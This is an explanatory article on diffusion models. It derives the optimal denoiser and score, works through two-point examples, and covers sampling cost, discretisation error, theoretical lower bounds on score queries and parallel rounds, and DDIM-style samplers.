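# Cost and interpretability in diffusion models: why sampling is expensive and hard to explain, and what has been tried

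## What does a diffusion model compute when it generates something?

A diffusion model generates images, video, sound or text by starting from random noise and removing the noise a little at a time. To build one, researchers add known amounts of noise to a large collection of examples and train a neural network to remove it. To generate a picture, they run the network on pure noise, use its output to remove some of that noise, and repeat the process on the result until a clean picture remains.

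*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes three lines of work behind these models. The first, from 2015, treats generation as removing noise step by step. The second, from 2019, learns the direction in which data become more probable. The third, from 2022, learns a velocity that carries noise to data. The book shows that the three descriptions are mathematically equivalent, which is why one trained network can serve all of them.

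Generation takes a lot of computation because the network is large and has to run many times for every output. It is also hard to explain in words what the network does on each run. Both problems stem from the quantity the network estimates, which we can write down exactly for a small enough dataset.

### Adding noise and learning to remove it

To a computer an image is a list of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 of them. Call the list y. To add noise, draw a second list z of the same length, each entry an independent draw from the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and compute

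x = y + σz

The number σ is the noise level. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022), whose notation much of the field has adopted, scales images so that pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.5, and varies σ from 0.002 to 80. The noise is invisible at 0.002, but at 80 it is 160 times as strong as the image. Since x is then practically pure noise, a sampler can start from random numbers and treat them as a very noisy image.

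Each training step takes an example y, picks a noise level σ, draws z, forms x, and feeds x and σ into the network. The network outputs D(x, σ), its estimate of y, which is a list of the same length. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce, on average, the squared distance between the estimate and y, ‖D(x, σ) − y‖². This procedure doesn't generate anything. The network only solves denoising problems, at every noise level, so researchers call it a denoiser.

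Training is more useful at some noise levels than at others. Karras and colleagues measured the penalty at each level after training and found that it had dropped substantially only in the middle of the range. At very low σ, the remaining noise is both hard to detect and too faint to matter. At very high σ, the best answer is always close to the average of the whole dataset, so there is little more to learn. They therefore concentrated training around σ ≈ 0.3. Because x is already nearly right at low noise, their D blends the noisy input with the network's raw output, and the input's share grows as σ shrinks.

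### The optimal denoiser

Many different clean pictures could have produced a very noisy x, but the network can output only one picture. For a finite training set, you can find the output that makes the penalty smallest with a few lines of school calculus, and Karras and colleagues give the full derivation in an appendix.

Let the training set be y_1, y_2, …, y_N, all equally likely. Fix one noisy input x and one noise level σ. Example y_i could have produced x if the noise happened to equal the difference between them, and the bell curve makes the likelihood of that proportional to

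p_i = exp(−‖x − y_i‖² / 2σ²)

where ‖x − y_i‖ is the ordinary distance between the two lists of numbers. The average penalty for outputting D at this x is then proportional to

p_1‖D − y_1‖² + p_2‖D − y_2‖² + … + p_N‖D − y_N‖²

Since D may take a different value at every x, it is enough to minimise this sum one x at a time. The sum is bowl-shaped in D, so the minimum lies where the derivative vanishes, that is, where the p_i(D − y_i) add up to zero. Solving for D gives

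D(x, σ) = w_1y_1 + w_2y_2 + … + w_Ny_N, with w_i = p_i / (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_N)

The weights are the softmax of the negative squared distances divided by 2σ². The softmax exponentiates each number and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, so the weights are positive and sum to one. The optimal denoiser is therefore a weighted average of the training examples in which the examples nearest to x count most. *Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective* (2023) derives the same weighted average for any finite set of points.

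The noise level σ determines how strongly the weights favour the nearest example. Suppose x lies at squared distance 100 from one training picture and 104 from another. With σ = 1, the nearer picture gets about 88% of the weight. With σ = 10, it gets 50.5%, and the output is nearly an even mixture of the two. Karras and colleagues evaluated the formula on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and found that the outputs approach the mean of the dataset as σ rises, with most of the change happening in a fairly narrow band of noise levels.

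The same reasoning works when the data are not a finite list. The best output is the conditional mean, which is the average of all clean y that could have produced x, each weighted by its probability given x. For a finite training set, the formula has no learned parts, and a network that matched it perfectly would end every run on a copy of a training example. Yet trained models produce new pictures, and why they do is a central question in attempts to explain them.

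### The smallest case: two data points

A dataset with only two members, the numbers +1 and −1, is enough to see all of this. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, use it as a worked example. The two likelihoods are exp(−(x − 1)²/2σ²) and exp(−(x + 1)²/2σ²). Multiply out the squares: the terms x² and 1 appear in both and cancel, leaving e^(x/σ²) for the point +1 and e^(−x/σ²) for the point −1. The weighted average is therefore

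D(x, σ) = (e^(x/σ²) − e^(−x/σ²)) / (e^(x/σ²) + e^(−x/σ²)) = tanh(x/σ²)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1 and passes through the origin. For an input of x = 0.5, the output depends on the noise level as follows.

| Noise level σ | Weight on +1 | Denoiser output D(0.5, σ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.964 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.462 |
| 2 | 0.562 | 0.124 |
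| 5 | 0.510 | 0.020 |

At low noise the denoiser's output is close to +1. At high noise it is close to 0, which is the mean of the dataset but not a member of it. Buchanan and colleagues conclude that a single pass of even a perfect denoiser over a very noisy input does not produce a realistic sample, because the output is an average of the possibilities. In images, this average looks blurry.

### From the denoiser to the score and the velocity

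The probability density of the noisy data at noise level σ, written p(x, σ), is the sum of bell-shaped bumps of width σ, one centered on each training example. The score is the gradient of the logarithm of this density, and it points in the direction in which the density increases fastest.

The denoiser gives the score almost for free. Differentiating the bump on y_i multiplies it by (y_i − x)/σ². Taking the logarithm's gradient divides everything by the sum of the bumps, which turns the bump heights into the same weights w_i as before. What is left is the weighted average of (y_i − x)/σ², and so

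score(x, σ) = (D(x, σ) − x) / σ²

This is Tweedie's formula, which Buchanan and colleagues prove for general data. Calculating p itself for images requires a normalising constant that nobody can compute in practice, but the score does not involve that constant. The score here is that of the noisy data. At high σ it points roughly at the dataset mean, and it points at particular examples only at low σ.

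A sampler needs one more thing, a rule for how x should move as the noise level falls. The difference x − D is the denoiser's estimate of the noise in x, and dividing by σ gives an estimate of z. Now if y and z stayed fixed, then x = y + σz would change by z for each unit of σ. Putting the estimate in place of the unknown z gives the sampling equation

dx/dσ = (x − D(x, σ)) / σ

The right-hand side is the velocity. That substitution helps in remembering the equation but doesn't prove it. The equation is justified because motion under it carries the distribution of noisy data at one noise level exactly onto the distribution at any other, a result Karras and colleagues take from earlier work by Yang Song and others. A starting point drawn at σ = 80 and moved without error down to σ = 0 is therefore very nearly a random draw from the data.

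Nobody can follow the equation without error, since D changes all along the way. The simplest approximation, Euler's method, holds the velocity constant over a short interval:

x_new = x + (σ_new − σ) · (x − D(x, σ)) / σ

For the two-point dataset with x = 1 and σ = 1, the denoiser gives tanh(1) = 0.762, so the velocity is 0.238. A step down to σ = 0.5 moves x to 1 − 0.5 × 0.238 = 0.881. This is the average of the old x and the denoiser's output, with equal weights because the noise level has halved. Buchanan and colleagues derive the same update by computing the expected value of the slightly less noisy state given the current one. A single step to σ = 0 would land on the denoiser's output, 0.762, which is neither data point, so a sampler takes many smaller steps.

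A deterministic sampler only follows the sampling equation, so the starting noise determines the result. A random sampler also adds fresh noise at each step and removes correspondingly more. This can correct errors from earlier steps but also introduces new ones.

### The straight-line path

Recent models mostly describe the journey between data and noise a little differently. Instead of piling noise on top of y, they fade y out while fading the noise in:

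x_t = (1 − t)y + tz

Here t runs from 0, clean data, to 1, pure noise. For a given pair of y and z, the point on this path moves at the constant velocity z − y, and developers train the network to output that velocity, again with a squared penalty. The path is usually called rectified flow, and the training method flow matching. Some papers, including *How Generative Models Generate* (2026), reverse the direction of time, so t = 1 is the data and the velocity has the opposite sign.

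The same argument as before applies to what the network learns. Many pairs of y and z pass through the same x_t, the network has only one output there, and squared error makes the best output the average of z − y over all of them. Writing v for that average, *h-Flow* (2026) gives the conversions:

D = x_t − t·v

score = ((1 − t)D − x_t) / t²

The first line can be rearranged as v = (x_t − D)/t, which has the same form as the sampling equation with t in place of σ. Dividing x_t by (1 − t) gives y + (t/(1 − t))z, which is the original noising formula with σ = t/(1 − t). A straight-path model therefore solves the same denoising problems, with the noise level labeled by t instead of σ. For example, t = 0.5 corresponds to σ = 1, and t = 0.9 to σ = 9.

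*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the image generator Stable Diffusion 3, points out that a sampler could cross a truly straight path in a single step. But samples follow curved paths under the learned velocity. Although a straight line joins each pair of noise and data, these lines cross in conflicting directions, and the network has to average over them (*Optimal Transport Flow Matching by Design*, 2026).

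The straight path alone was not enough to beat the older recipes. Esser and colleagues trained 61 variants on two datasets and ranked them by image quality and agreement with the prompt, under 24 combinations of settings. The plain straight path, with t drawn evenly between 0 and 1, had an average rank of 5.67, behind an older formulation at 2.88. When they drew t more often from the middle of the range, where the velocity is hardest to predict, the straight path ranked first, at 1.54. It has since become the common choice. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026), a study of how image generators handle prompts, reports that every text-to-image model it considers uses flow matching.

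### What a working system adds

Papers report how many times the network runs to generate a sample as the number of function evaluations, or NFE. Karras and colleagues note that these runs account for nearly all the computing time, so halving the NFE roughly halves the time. A single step can take more than one evaluation. Their preferred sampler evaluates the network twice on every step except the last, so it generates a small image in 18 steps using 35 evaluations.

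Guidance is another reason the two counts differ. To make an image follow its prompt more closely, a sampler can run the network once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerate the difference:

v_guided = v_without + ω(v_with − v_without)

With ω = 1 the result is the prompted output, and larger values push it further in the prompt's direction. Running the network twice doubles the computation in each step. According to *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), a study of the safety of fast image generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large does run the network twice, while FLUX Dev, another image generator, takes the guidance strength as an extra input and approximates the guided result in one run.

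Most large image models denoise a compressed version of an image rather than its pixels. They use an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses the image to a shorter list of numbers, called a code, and a decoder network rebuilds the image from it. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) describes the field's move from denoising pixels to denoising these codes. The space of codes is called the latent space. Everything above still applies, with y standing for the code of an image. The decoder needs to run only once, at the end, and the states along the way are grids of latent numbers that must be decoded before anyone can view them as pictures.

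Researchers usually judge generated images by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). They pass a large batch of generated images (50,000 in Karras and colleagues' tests) and a set of real ones through an image classifier, then measure how far apart the two sets are in the classifier's internal features, with a lower score being better. Scores are comparable only if they use the same features, and Esser and colleagues used features from a different network. FID also doesn't measure how good an individual image looks. On 32-by-32 images, Karras and colleagues saw reasonable quality at about 13 network evaluations, while FID kept improving until 35.

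The network usually has one of two designs. The U-Net shrinks the image through a series of layers and then enlarges it, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. The diffusion transformer cuts the latent grid into small patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. *MiniDog* (2026), a project that trained a small image generator on four consumer graphics cards, says the transformer has replaced the U-Net. In Stable Diffusion 3, each patch covers 2 by 2 latent cells, so a 128 by 128 latent grid becomes a sequence of 4,096 patches, and the words of the prompt join the same sequence. A network can generate text in a similar way by starting with masked words instead of noise and filling them in over several passes.

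## Why does sampling take many steps, and is there a minimum?

Most of the cost of generating an image or a video comes from running the network over and over. To a first approximation,

time = fixed cost + steps × guidance passes × time for one network evaluation

The fixed part of the compute covers work done once, chiefly encoding the prompt and decoding the finished latent. Guidance takes two network passes per step, or one if the network accepts the guidance strength as an input. In *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025) built a model of this form for an open video generator and tested it by varying the number of steps from 1 to 200. Time and energy rose linearly with the number of steps, within 2% of the prediction.

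### What one image and one video cost

In *Same Seed, Different Picture?*, Duan, Feng and colleagues (2026) timed FLUX.2-dev, an open image generator from Black Forest Labs, on one high-end workstation GPU. Generating a 1024 by 1024 image, from drawing the noise to the finished picture, took 51.0 seconds with the default 50 steps and 4.18 seconds with 4 steps. The 46 extra steps therefore took about 1.02 seconds each, which leaves about 0.1 seconds for everything else that was timed. Each step evaluates the model only once, because the model takes the guidance strength as an input, so the 50-step time is almost entirely 50 steps × 1 evaluation × 1.02 seconds.

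Qwen-Image, another large generator in the same tests, took 29.9 seconds for 50 steps, or 0.60 seconds per step. Each step runs the network twice, once with the prompt and once without, so the 50 steps took 100 evaluations of about 0.30 seconds each. Duan and colleagues count each pair as one evaluation, while other papers count it as two, so NFE figures are comparable only between papers that count the same way.

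Generating video takes far more time and energy. Delavande and colleagues ran Wan2.1-14B, an open video model with 14 billion parameters, at its default 50 steps on an NVIDIA H100. A clip of 81 frames at 720 by 1280 pixels, a little over five seconds of video, took 1,875 seconds (31 minutes), or 37.5 seconds per step. It used about 415 watt-hours, of which the GPU drew 360. A profiling run of a Wan model in *Adaptive-WAM* (2026) took 80 network passes for 40 steps because of guidance. If the 14-billion-parameter model works the same way, the clip needed 100 passes of about 19 seconds each.

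A single evaluation is so slow because the transformer processes the whole clip at once. After Wan's compression, the clip is a sequence of about 76,000 patches, compared with 4,096 for a Stable Diffusion 3 image. Attention, the operation that lets patches exchange information, compares every patch with every other, so its compute grows with the square of the sequence length. Doubling the number of frames can therefore nearly quadruple the total compute, while doubling the number of steps only doubles it.

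The number of steps can affect energy use more than the size of the network does. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the energy use of many generators at their default settings. Hunyuan-DiT, which has 1.5 billion parameters, used more energy per image than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which has 8.1 billion, largely because it ran 50 steps instead of 28.

The fixed part of the sampling time limits how much time fewer steps can save, even though it looks negligible at 50 steps. *Four-Step Text-Bearing Image Generation via Distillation with Local Response Regularization* (2026) reports that the image generator GLM-Image takes 5.82 seconds with 50 denoising steps and 1.74 seconds in a version retrained to use 4. The number of steps fell by a factor of 12.5, but the time fell only by a factor of 3.3. Solving the timing formula for these two measurements gives 0.09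 seconds per step and 1.39 seconds of fixed time. Even with no denoising steps, the generator could run at most about 4.2 times faster than the original.

Video decoders can cause the same problem. For Wan2.2-5B, a smaller video model, *Where Compute Matters* (2026) reports that one evaluation on a 121-frame clip takes 3.2 seconds, while decoding the result takes 14 seconds, or 31 if the decoder works tile by tile. A sampler that used three evaluations would spend longer decoding than denoising, unless it used a lightweight decoder, which takes 0.2 seconds.

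Fifty steps is already far fewer than the 1,000 used by DDPM, the 2020 model that much of the field built on, and each step is a full run of the network (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The leading image generators before DDPM were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator to fool a second network and make a picture in a single pass. DDIM, a deterministic sampler, and later solvers cut the number of runs to tens without retraining the network. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration*, by Mao and colleagues, reports that running these standard samplers for fewer than ten steps visibly damages the output.

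### Why one step is not enough

A dataset with only two members, +1 and −1, shows what goes wrong. Its perfect denoiser is D(x, σ) = tanh(x/σ²), so any error in this example comes from the sampler, not the network. Sampling starts at x = 8, an ordinary draw when the noise has standard deviation σ = 10.

Euler's update can be rearranged as a mixture of the current state and the denoiser's output:

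x_new = (σ_new/σ) · x + (1 − σ_new/σ) · D(x, σ)

Going to σ_new = 0 in one step removes the first term and leaves D(8, 10) = tanh(0.08) = 0.08. At this noise level the denoiser's output is still close to the average of the two data points, and the sampler returns it as the final sample. Even a start at x = 30, three standard deviations out, gives only 0.29. Every one-step sample from this model lies between the two data points, and nearly all lie close to the middle.

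If the sampler stops once on the way, at σ = 1, the state there is 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.87. With far less noise at this point, the denoiser returns tanh(0.87) = 0.70, and the last step ends at that value. With a second stop at σ = 0.3, the state there is 0.3 × 0.87 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.75, and the denoiser returns tanh(0.75/0.09), which is 1 to six decimal places.

| Noise levels visited | States before the last step | Final output |
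|---|---|---|
| 10 → 0 | 8 | 0.08 |
| 10 → 1 → 0 | 8, 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 10 → 1 → 0.3 → 0 | 8, 0.87, 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 10 → 0.3 → 0 | 8, 0.32 | 1.00 |

The bottom row reaches the data point in two steps because it stops once, at a noise level where the denoiser can tell the two points apart. So the placement of the steps matters as well as their number. Using a single stop is less reliable, though. Starting from x = 2, sampling ends at 0.71 with a stop at 0.3 alone, and at 0.98 with stops at both 1 and 0.3.

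### Discretisation error

The three-step run ends at the right answer, but its intermediate values are wrong. We can find the exact path in this example because samples in one dimension keep their order as the noise falls. At σ = 10, about 78.7% of the noisy data lie below x = 8, and the exact path stays at that percentile. It passes through 1.22 at σ = 1 and 1.06 at σ = 0.3, where the sampler was at 0.87 and 0.75, and ends at 1.

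The gap exists because Euler's method uses the velocity at the start of each step for the whole step. On the exact path, the velocity falls from 0.79 at σ = 10 to 0.38 at σ = 1 and 0.19 at σ = 0.3. A sampler that keeps moving at 0.79 from σ = 10 to σ = 1 therefore overshoots towards zero. This error, called discretisation error, arises whenever a computer follows a curved path in straight pieces.

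A standard estimate is that the error over one short step is roughly proportional to the square of the step's length times how fast the velocity is changing. Halving the step length doubles the number of steps but quarters the error in each, so the total error roughly halves. In real models, the velocity changes because the average that the denoiser predicts shifts as the noise falls, even in models trained on straight paths.

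For data that follow a bell curve in many dimensions, the error has an exact formula. Perbost, Bach and Marion (2026), in *Diffusion Removes Langevin's Conditioning Dependence*, worked it out for a random sampler with perfect scores and well-chosen settings. Measured as the typical distance by which the samples would have to move to match the data, the error after N steps approaches

(5/8) × (overall spread of the data) × log N / N

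The error is about 2.9% of the spread at 100 steps and 0.43% at 1,000, so ten times the computation reduces it by a factor of nearly seven.

The same analysis gives a reason for starting at high noise. Langevin sampling, an older family of methods, uses only the score of the clean data and takes many small random steps along it. Suppose the variance of the data is a million times larger in one direction than in another. The narrow direction limits the step size so much that a sample needs about a million steps to spread out along the wide one. In a test by Perbost and colleagues with this ratio in 1,000 dimensions, the Langevin error hardly changed until the step count reached roughly a million, while the diffusion sampler followed its formula from about 100 steps on. Adding noise makes the variances more similar. If two directions have variances of 1 and one millionth, adding noise of variance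 1 to both reduces the ratio from a million to about 2. The sampler can then settle the broad shape while the variances are similar and deal with the narrow directions later.

In a large image model, discretisation error changes what the picture shows. Starting from the same noise, a deterministic sampler should ideally produce the same image in a few steps as in many. Duan and colleagues tested this on FLUX.1-dev with LPIPS, which scores how different two images look. The 4-step images were on average 0.62 away from the 50-step images made from the same noise, which is further apart than two 50-step images made from different noise for the same prompt (0.58). The 50-step and 100-step images made from the same noise differed by only 0.20. Some of the difference in the 4-step images was blur, but subjects, colours and layout changed too.

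Duan and colleagues also found where much of the error in short samplers arises. They took samplers with 2 to 4 steps, already tuned for that length, and replaced the state partway through with the one a 50-step run had reached at about the same noise level (t = 0.9 on the straight path, or σ = 9). This reduced the distance to the 50-step image by 25 to 52% across four models. A short sampler covers all the noise levels above that point in one or two steps, and the image's composition is settled there. Similarly, in the two-point example, the denoiser's output at σ = 10 is only 0.08, but its sign already matches that of the point where the sample will end.

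Using fewer steps also makes images match their prompts somewhat less closely. In a test in *FARE* (2026), going from 20 steps to 5 cut the energy used per image from 355 to 111 joules, but a standard score for how well an image matches its prompt fell from 0.296 to 0.241.

Samplers that place their steps well, or that estimate how the velocity is about to change, reduce discretisation error with the same number of network evaluations. The next section covers them. There may also be a minimum number of steps that any sampler needs.

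### A lower bound on score queries

In *Query Lower Bounds for Diffusion Sampling*, Xun and Price (2026) prove that sampling requires a minimum number of queries in the worst case. In each query, the algorithm picks any point x and noise level σ and receives an estimate of the score of the noisy data there. It can use earlier answers to choose each query and do unlimited computation between queries, but it has no other access to the data. Fixed formulas convert the score into the denoiser's output or the velocity, so one query corresponds to one network evaluation in both ordinary diffusion models and straight-path models.

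The theorem makes two assumptions, both favourable to the algorithm. The first is that the data lie within a fixed range in every coordinate, with a little Gaussian noise of fixed size added. The second is that the score estimates are accurate at every noise level, with an error that shrinks as some power of 1/d, where d is the number of coordinates. This error is averaged over the distribution of noisy data, so the estimates can take any value at points that noisy data almost never reach. Training gives the same kind of guarantee, because a network is trained only on noisy versions of real examples.

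Under these assumptions, every algorithm needs on the order of √d queries, up to logarithmic factors, for some datasets, even to meet a very loose standard of accuracy. Xun and Price measure error by total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. With fewer than about √d queries, the error on these datasets is 0.99 or worse. Earlier work had shown that the ordinary DDPM sampler reaches an error of 0.01 with about d queries, so the number needed in the worst case lies somewhere between √d and d.

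The proof uses data built from the corners of a d-dimensional cube, which are the 2^d points whose coordinates are all +1 or −1. Each data point is one of n randomly chosen corners plus a little noise. The sampling algorithm isn't given n, which may be anything up to an exponential in d. To produce even one decent sample, the algorithm has to find at least one of the chosen corners.

A query at (x, σ) effectively gives the algorithm a weighted average of the chosen corners, with those near x counting most. Suppose for simplicity that the noise vector always has length exactly σ√d. Then only chosen corners at that distance from x could have produced x, so the average includes only those. What the average reveals depends on how many there are, and there are three cases.

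- If a great many chosen corners lie at that distance, their average is almost the same as the average over all the corners of the cube there. The query returns practically the same answer whichever corners were chosen.
- If there are almost certainly none, then x is a place where noisy data never fall. The accuracy guarantee says nothing about such places, so the estimate there may again be the generic one for the full cube.
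- Only if the expected number is neither huge nor tiny does the answer depend on which corners were chosen.

At a given noise level, a query is informative only if n lies in a certain window. If the noise has fixed length, the window covers values of n within a factor of some power of d. Since n can vary by a factor exponential in d, covering its possible values takes about d/log d windows, each with its own noise level.

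The length of real Gaussian noise varies slightly, which lowers the number of noise levels needed to about √d. With d = 10,000, the squared length of the noise, in units of σ², averages 10,000 and typically differs from that by about 140. Corners at slightly different distances therefore all contribute, with weights that differ by factors like e^70. This widens the window to a factor of roughly e^√d in n. The range of n is exponential in d, so covering it takes about d/√d = √d windows. An algorithm that tries fewer noise levels than this will probably get only generic answers, which contain no information about where the corners are, so its output cannot land on them. In simulations by Xun and Price with d from 512 to 32,768, the window of informative noise levels narrowed in proportion to 1/√d.

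The two-point dataset has a mild version of this window. Its denoiser gives almost no information about which point is coming at σ = 10 but clearly indicates one at σ = 0.3, and the shortcut in the bottom row of the table worked because it stopped at the right noise level. In Xun and Price's construction, the transition is far sharper and its noise level is not known in advance, so the obstacle is finding that level, even for a sampler with no discretisation error. The tests on FLUX and the other image models suggest that real few-step samplers have the opposite problem. Their developers know which noise levels matter, but it is hard to cross them in so few steps.

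The bound depends on how large the errors in the score estimates can be in rare places. If large errors are exponentially rare, Xun and Price prove only that d^(1/4) queries are necessary. It is not known whether any such lower bound holds when the scores are exact, or when they must come from a neural network of reasonable size.

*Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models* (Chen and Wang, 2026) shows that the √d lower bound is tight when the data are random corners of a cube. Its algorithm spends about √d queries locating the critical window. Above the window, the score is nearly the generic one, so no more queries are needed. Below it, the denoiser's output is so close to a single corner that rounding recovers that corner. Pushing the general lower bound towards d will therefore require harder data.

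They also compare this with masked diffusion, which generates text by filling in hidden words. On the same data, masked diffusion can need about d queries, because its window takes up roughly 1/d of the noise range instead of 1/√d. This is evidence against the common explanation that masked models are harder to speed up because they cannot change a word once they have filled it in.

### Why practice gets by with fewer

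The theorem omits constants and logarithms, so it does not give a number of steps for a real model. In practice, step counts don't seem to follow √d closely. The nine-frame video in the profiling run from *Adaptive-WAM* had 224,640 latent numbers, whose square root is 474, and the run used 40 steps. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 numbers, and Karras and colleagues' sampler generated them in 18 steps. The video has 73 times as many numbers but took only a little over twice as many steps.

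A lenient standard of quality cannot explain this, since the bound already holds for an error of 0.99. The most likely reason is that real data are nothing like random corners of a cube. The bound also applies to an algorithm that must work on every dataset in the class without knowing in advance at which noise levels the data take shape. Developers of an image model can search for those noise levels once, by trying schedules on one trained network, and reuse the best schedule for every image. Duan and colleagues adjusted the step placement and damped the opening step of FLUX.1-dev's official 4-step schedule, which reduced the distance between its images and the 50-step images from 0.63 to 0.49.

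Wainwright (2026), in *Denoising growth complexity*, gives a way to measure how much the data themselves demand. Let h be the average squared error of a perfect denoiser, that is, the part of the clean data that nobody could recover at a given noise level. It grows with the noise. Write s for σ², the variance of the noise. The complexity of the stretch between two noise levels is

H(a, b) = ½ ∫ h′(s)/s ds, taken from s = a to s = b

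where h′ is the rate at which the unavoidable error grows. Wainwright proves that a simple random sampler with exact scores makes a total error of at most

the sum, over all steps, of (s_old/s_new − 1) × H(s_new, s_old)

plus whatever error there was at the start. The error here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Each step thus has a price, which depends on how far it jumps and on how much the denoising problem changes along the way. Where h is flat, a long jump costs next to nothing. For short steps the estimate is tight to within a factor of about two.

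For the two-point dataset, h is about 0.99 at σ = 10, 0.90 at σ = 3, 0.45 at σ = 1 and 0.001 at σ = 0.3. Nearly all the growth happens between σ = 0.3 and σ = 3, so a sampler should concentrate its steps there. Adding more noise levels above σ = 10 would increase computation and gain almost nothing.

The number of steps needed for real data depends on the data's geometry. If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface in d-dimensional space, the number of steps grows with k, however large d is. A photograph has millions of pixels, but neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so k could be much smaller than d. If the data form tight clusters, the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the number of clusters, which is about 14 for a million clusters. This is consistent with Xun and Price's result, because the number of corners of their cube is exponential in d, so its logarithm grows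 in proportion to d. Chen and Wang give a related guarantee for text, in which the number of queries depends on how strongly the words in a sequence depend on one another and can be far smaller than the sequence length.

These guarantees show that data with simple geometry can be sampled in few steps. They do not establish that photographs or videos are simple enough to explain the 20 to 50 steps people use in practice, and Xun and Price list as an open problem which properties of real data allow few-step sampling. Wainwright's complexity can be estimated from noisy copies of the data, one range of noise levels at a time, and a developer can use the estimates to choose a schedule with a proven error bound.

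The lower bound applies only to algorithms whose sole access to the data is through score queries. A network retrained to jump straight from high noise to a finished sample, as a later section describes, no longer outputs scores. Xun and Price note that its training may have stored global information about the data in the weights, so their theorem may not apply to it. The search through noise levels is still necessary, but it can be done once, during training, instead of for every picture. If such a model then uses ordinary denoising steps to clean up its output, the bound covers those steps only when they are the sole source of information about the data.

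### Can more hardware replace more steps?

A bound on the number of queries does not bound the waiting time. Under Xun and Price's construction, an algorithm could query all √d noise levels at once on √d GPUs and find the informative one in a single round. Parallel samplers aim to reduce waiting time by guessing several future states of the trajectory, evaluating the network on all of them at the same time, and correcting the guesses until they agree. They use more total computation to finish sooner.

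Kou and Wang (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Parallel Diffusion Sampling*, ask how many rounds are necessary if each round allows up to a power of d simultaneous queries. The algorithm may query any points at any noise levels, but it must choose all the queries in a round before it sees any answer from that round. As usual, the score estimates are guaranteed to be accurate on average.

Kou and Wang's main result is that some datasets need about d^(1/3) rounds. To force the rounds to happen in order, they divide the coordinates into blocks and hide a separate set of random corners in each. They build score estimates that are informative about a block only if the query's coordinates in all the earlier blocks look like genuine noisy data, and generic otherwise. An algorithm that has not yet found the corners in the early blocks cannot construct such a query, so each round gives information about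 at most one new block.

This construction is allowed because accuracy is required only where noisy data fall, and genuine noisy data pass the test in every block almost every time. The exponent comes from a limit on the number of blocks. Each block needs a hidden set of a different size, and the sizes must be far enough apart that no single noise level gives information about two unopened blocks at once. With B blocks of d/B coordinates each, the gap between neighbouring sizes must be at least about √(B/d) on a scale of fixed length, ignoring logarithms. The B gaps fit only if B × √(B/d) is at most about 1, so B can be at most about d^(1/3).

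The data in this construction vary by nearly the same amount in every direction, so the difficulty does not come from a lopsided shape. Lopsided data can require more rounds. For uniform data inside a long, thin box whose sides shrink geometrically from one coordinate to the next, Kou and Wang prove that about d rounds are necessary, and they give an algorithm that needs no more than that. The box is an extreme case, though, since the ratio between its largest and smallest variances is exponential in d.

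These results show that no theorem can guarantee sampling in a number of rounds that grows only like a power of log d, assuming only that the dataset has a reasonable shape and the scores are accurate on average. They don't contradict the guarantees for existing parallel samplers, which rest on stronger assumptions, such as a limit on how sharply the score can change or a denoiser that is accurate at every point. They are also worst-case results, so they don't settle how many rounds real data needs. For the near-uniform data, a sequential algorithm can finish in about d^(5/6) queries, and it is not yet known whether the best number of rounds is closer to that or to d^(1/3).

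## How much can better samplers and cheaper steps save?

In 2020, DDPM ran its network 1,000 times per image. A little over two years later, samplers could produce good images with similar networks in 10 to 20 evaluations, without retraining. Most of that reduction came from better ways of moving between noise levels. Researchers have since tuned which noise levels the steps use, reused computation between steps and reduced the computation in each evaluation, with more mixed results.

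### Skipping steps

DDPM takes short steps because it randomly draws each slightly cleaner state from a bell curve, which describes the possible next states well only if the step is short. With the two-point dataset, +1 and −1, a single jump from σ = 10 to σ = 0 should land on each point about half the time, and no single bell curve can produce that split.

Song, Meng and Ermon (2020) pointed out in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* that DDPM's training penalty does not depend on the steps between noise levels. At noise level σ, it involves only a clean example plus noise of strength σ. They constructed a family of processes that produce the same noisy data at every level but link the levels differently. Training for any of them minimises DDPM's penalty, apart from how much weight each noise level gets. A network trained for DDPM therefore works for the whole family, including processes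 that visit only 50 of the 1,000 levels.

To take a step, first compute ẑ = (x − D)/σ, the estimate of the noise in x. Then

x_new = D + √(σ_new² − s²) · ẑ + s · (fresh noise)

This update starts from the estimated clean image D and adds back some of the estimated noise, plus new noise of strength s. The combined noise has strength σ_new for any s. Setting s = σ_new√(1 − σ_new²/σ²) gives DDPM. Setting s = 0 gives the deterministic sampler DDIM, whose update, D + (σ_new/σ)(x − D), is the same as Euler's method applied to the sampling equation.

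Song and colleagues measured FID for both samplers on the same CIFAR-10 network. They also tried a version of DDPM that adds more fresh noise, which DDPM's developers had used for CIFAR-10:

| Steps | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 41.1 | 18.4 | 8.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| DDPM, more fresh noise | 367 | 133 | 32.7 | 9.99 | 3.17 |
| DDIM | 13.4 | 6.84 | 4.67 | 4.16 | 4.04 |

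DDIM scores best at every step count except 1,000, where the noisier version of DDPM scores better. With few steps, that version scores by far the worst. DDPM took about 20 hours to generate 50,000 of these tiny images on a single graphics card of the time, while a GAN took less than a minute. DDIM with 50 steps would take about an hour.

Whether randomness helps also depends on the network. Karras and colleagues found that fresh noise helped the older CIFAR-10 networks a lot, but any amount of it made FID worse with their own better-trained network. Noise still helped on ImageNet, a much more varied collection of photographs.

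### Getting more out of each slope

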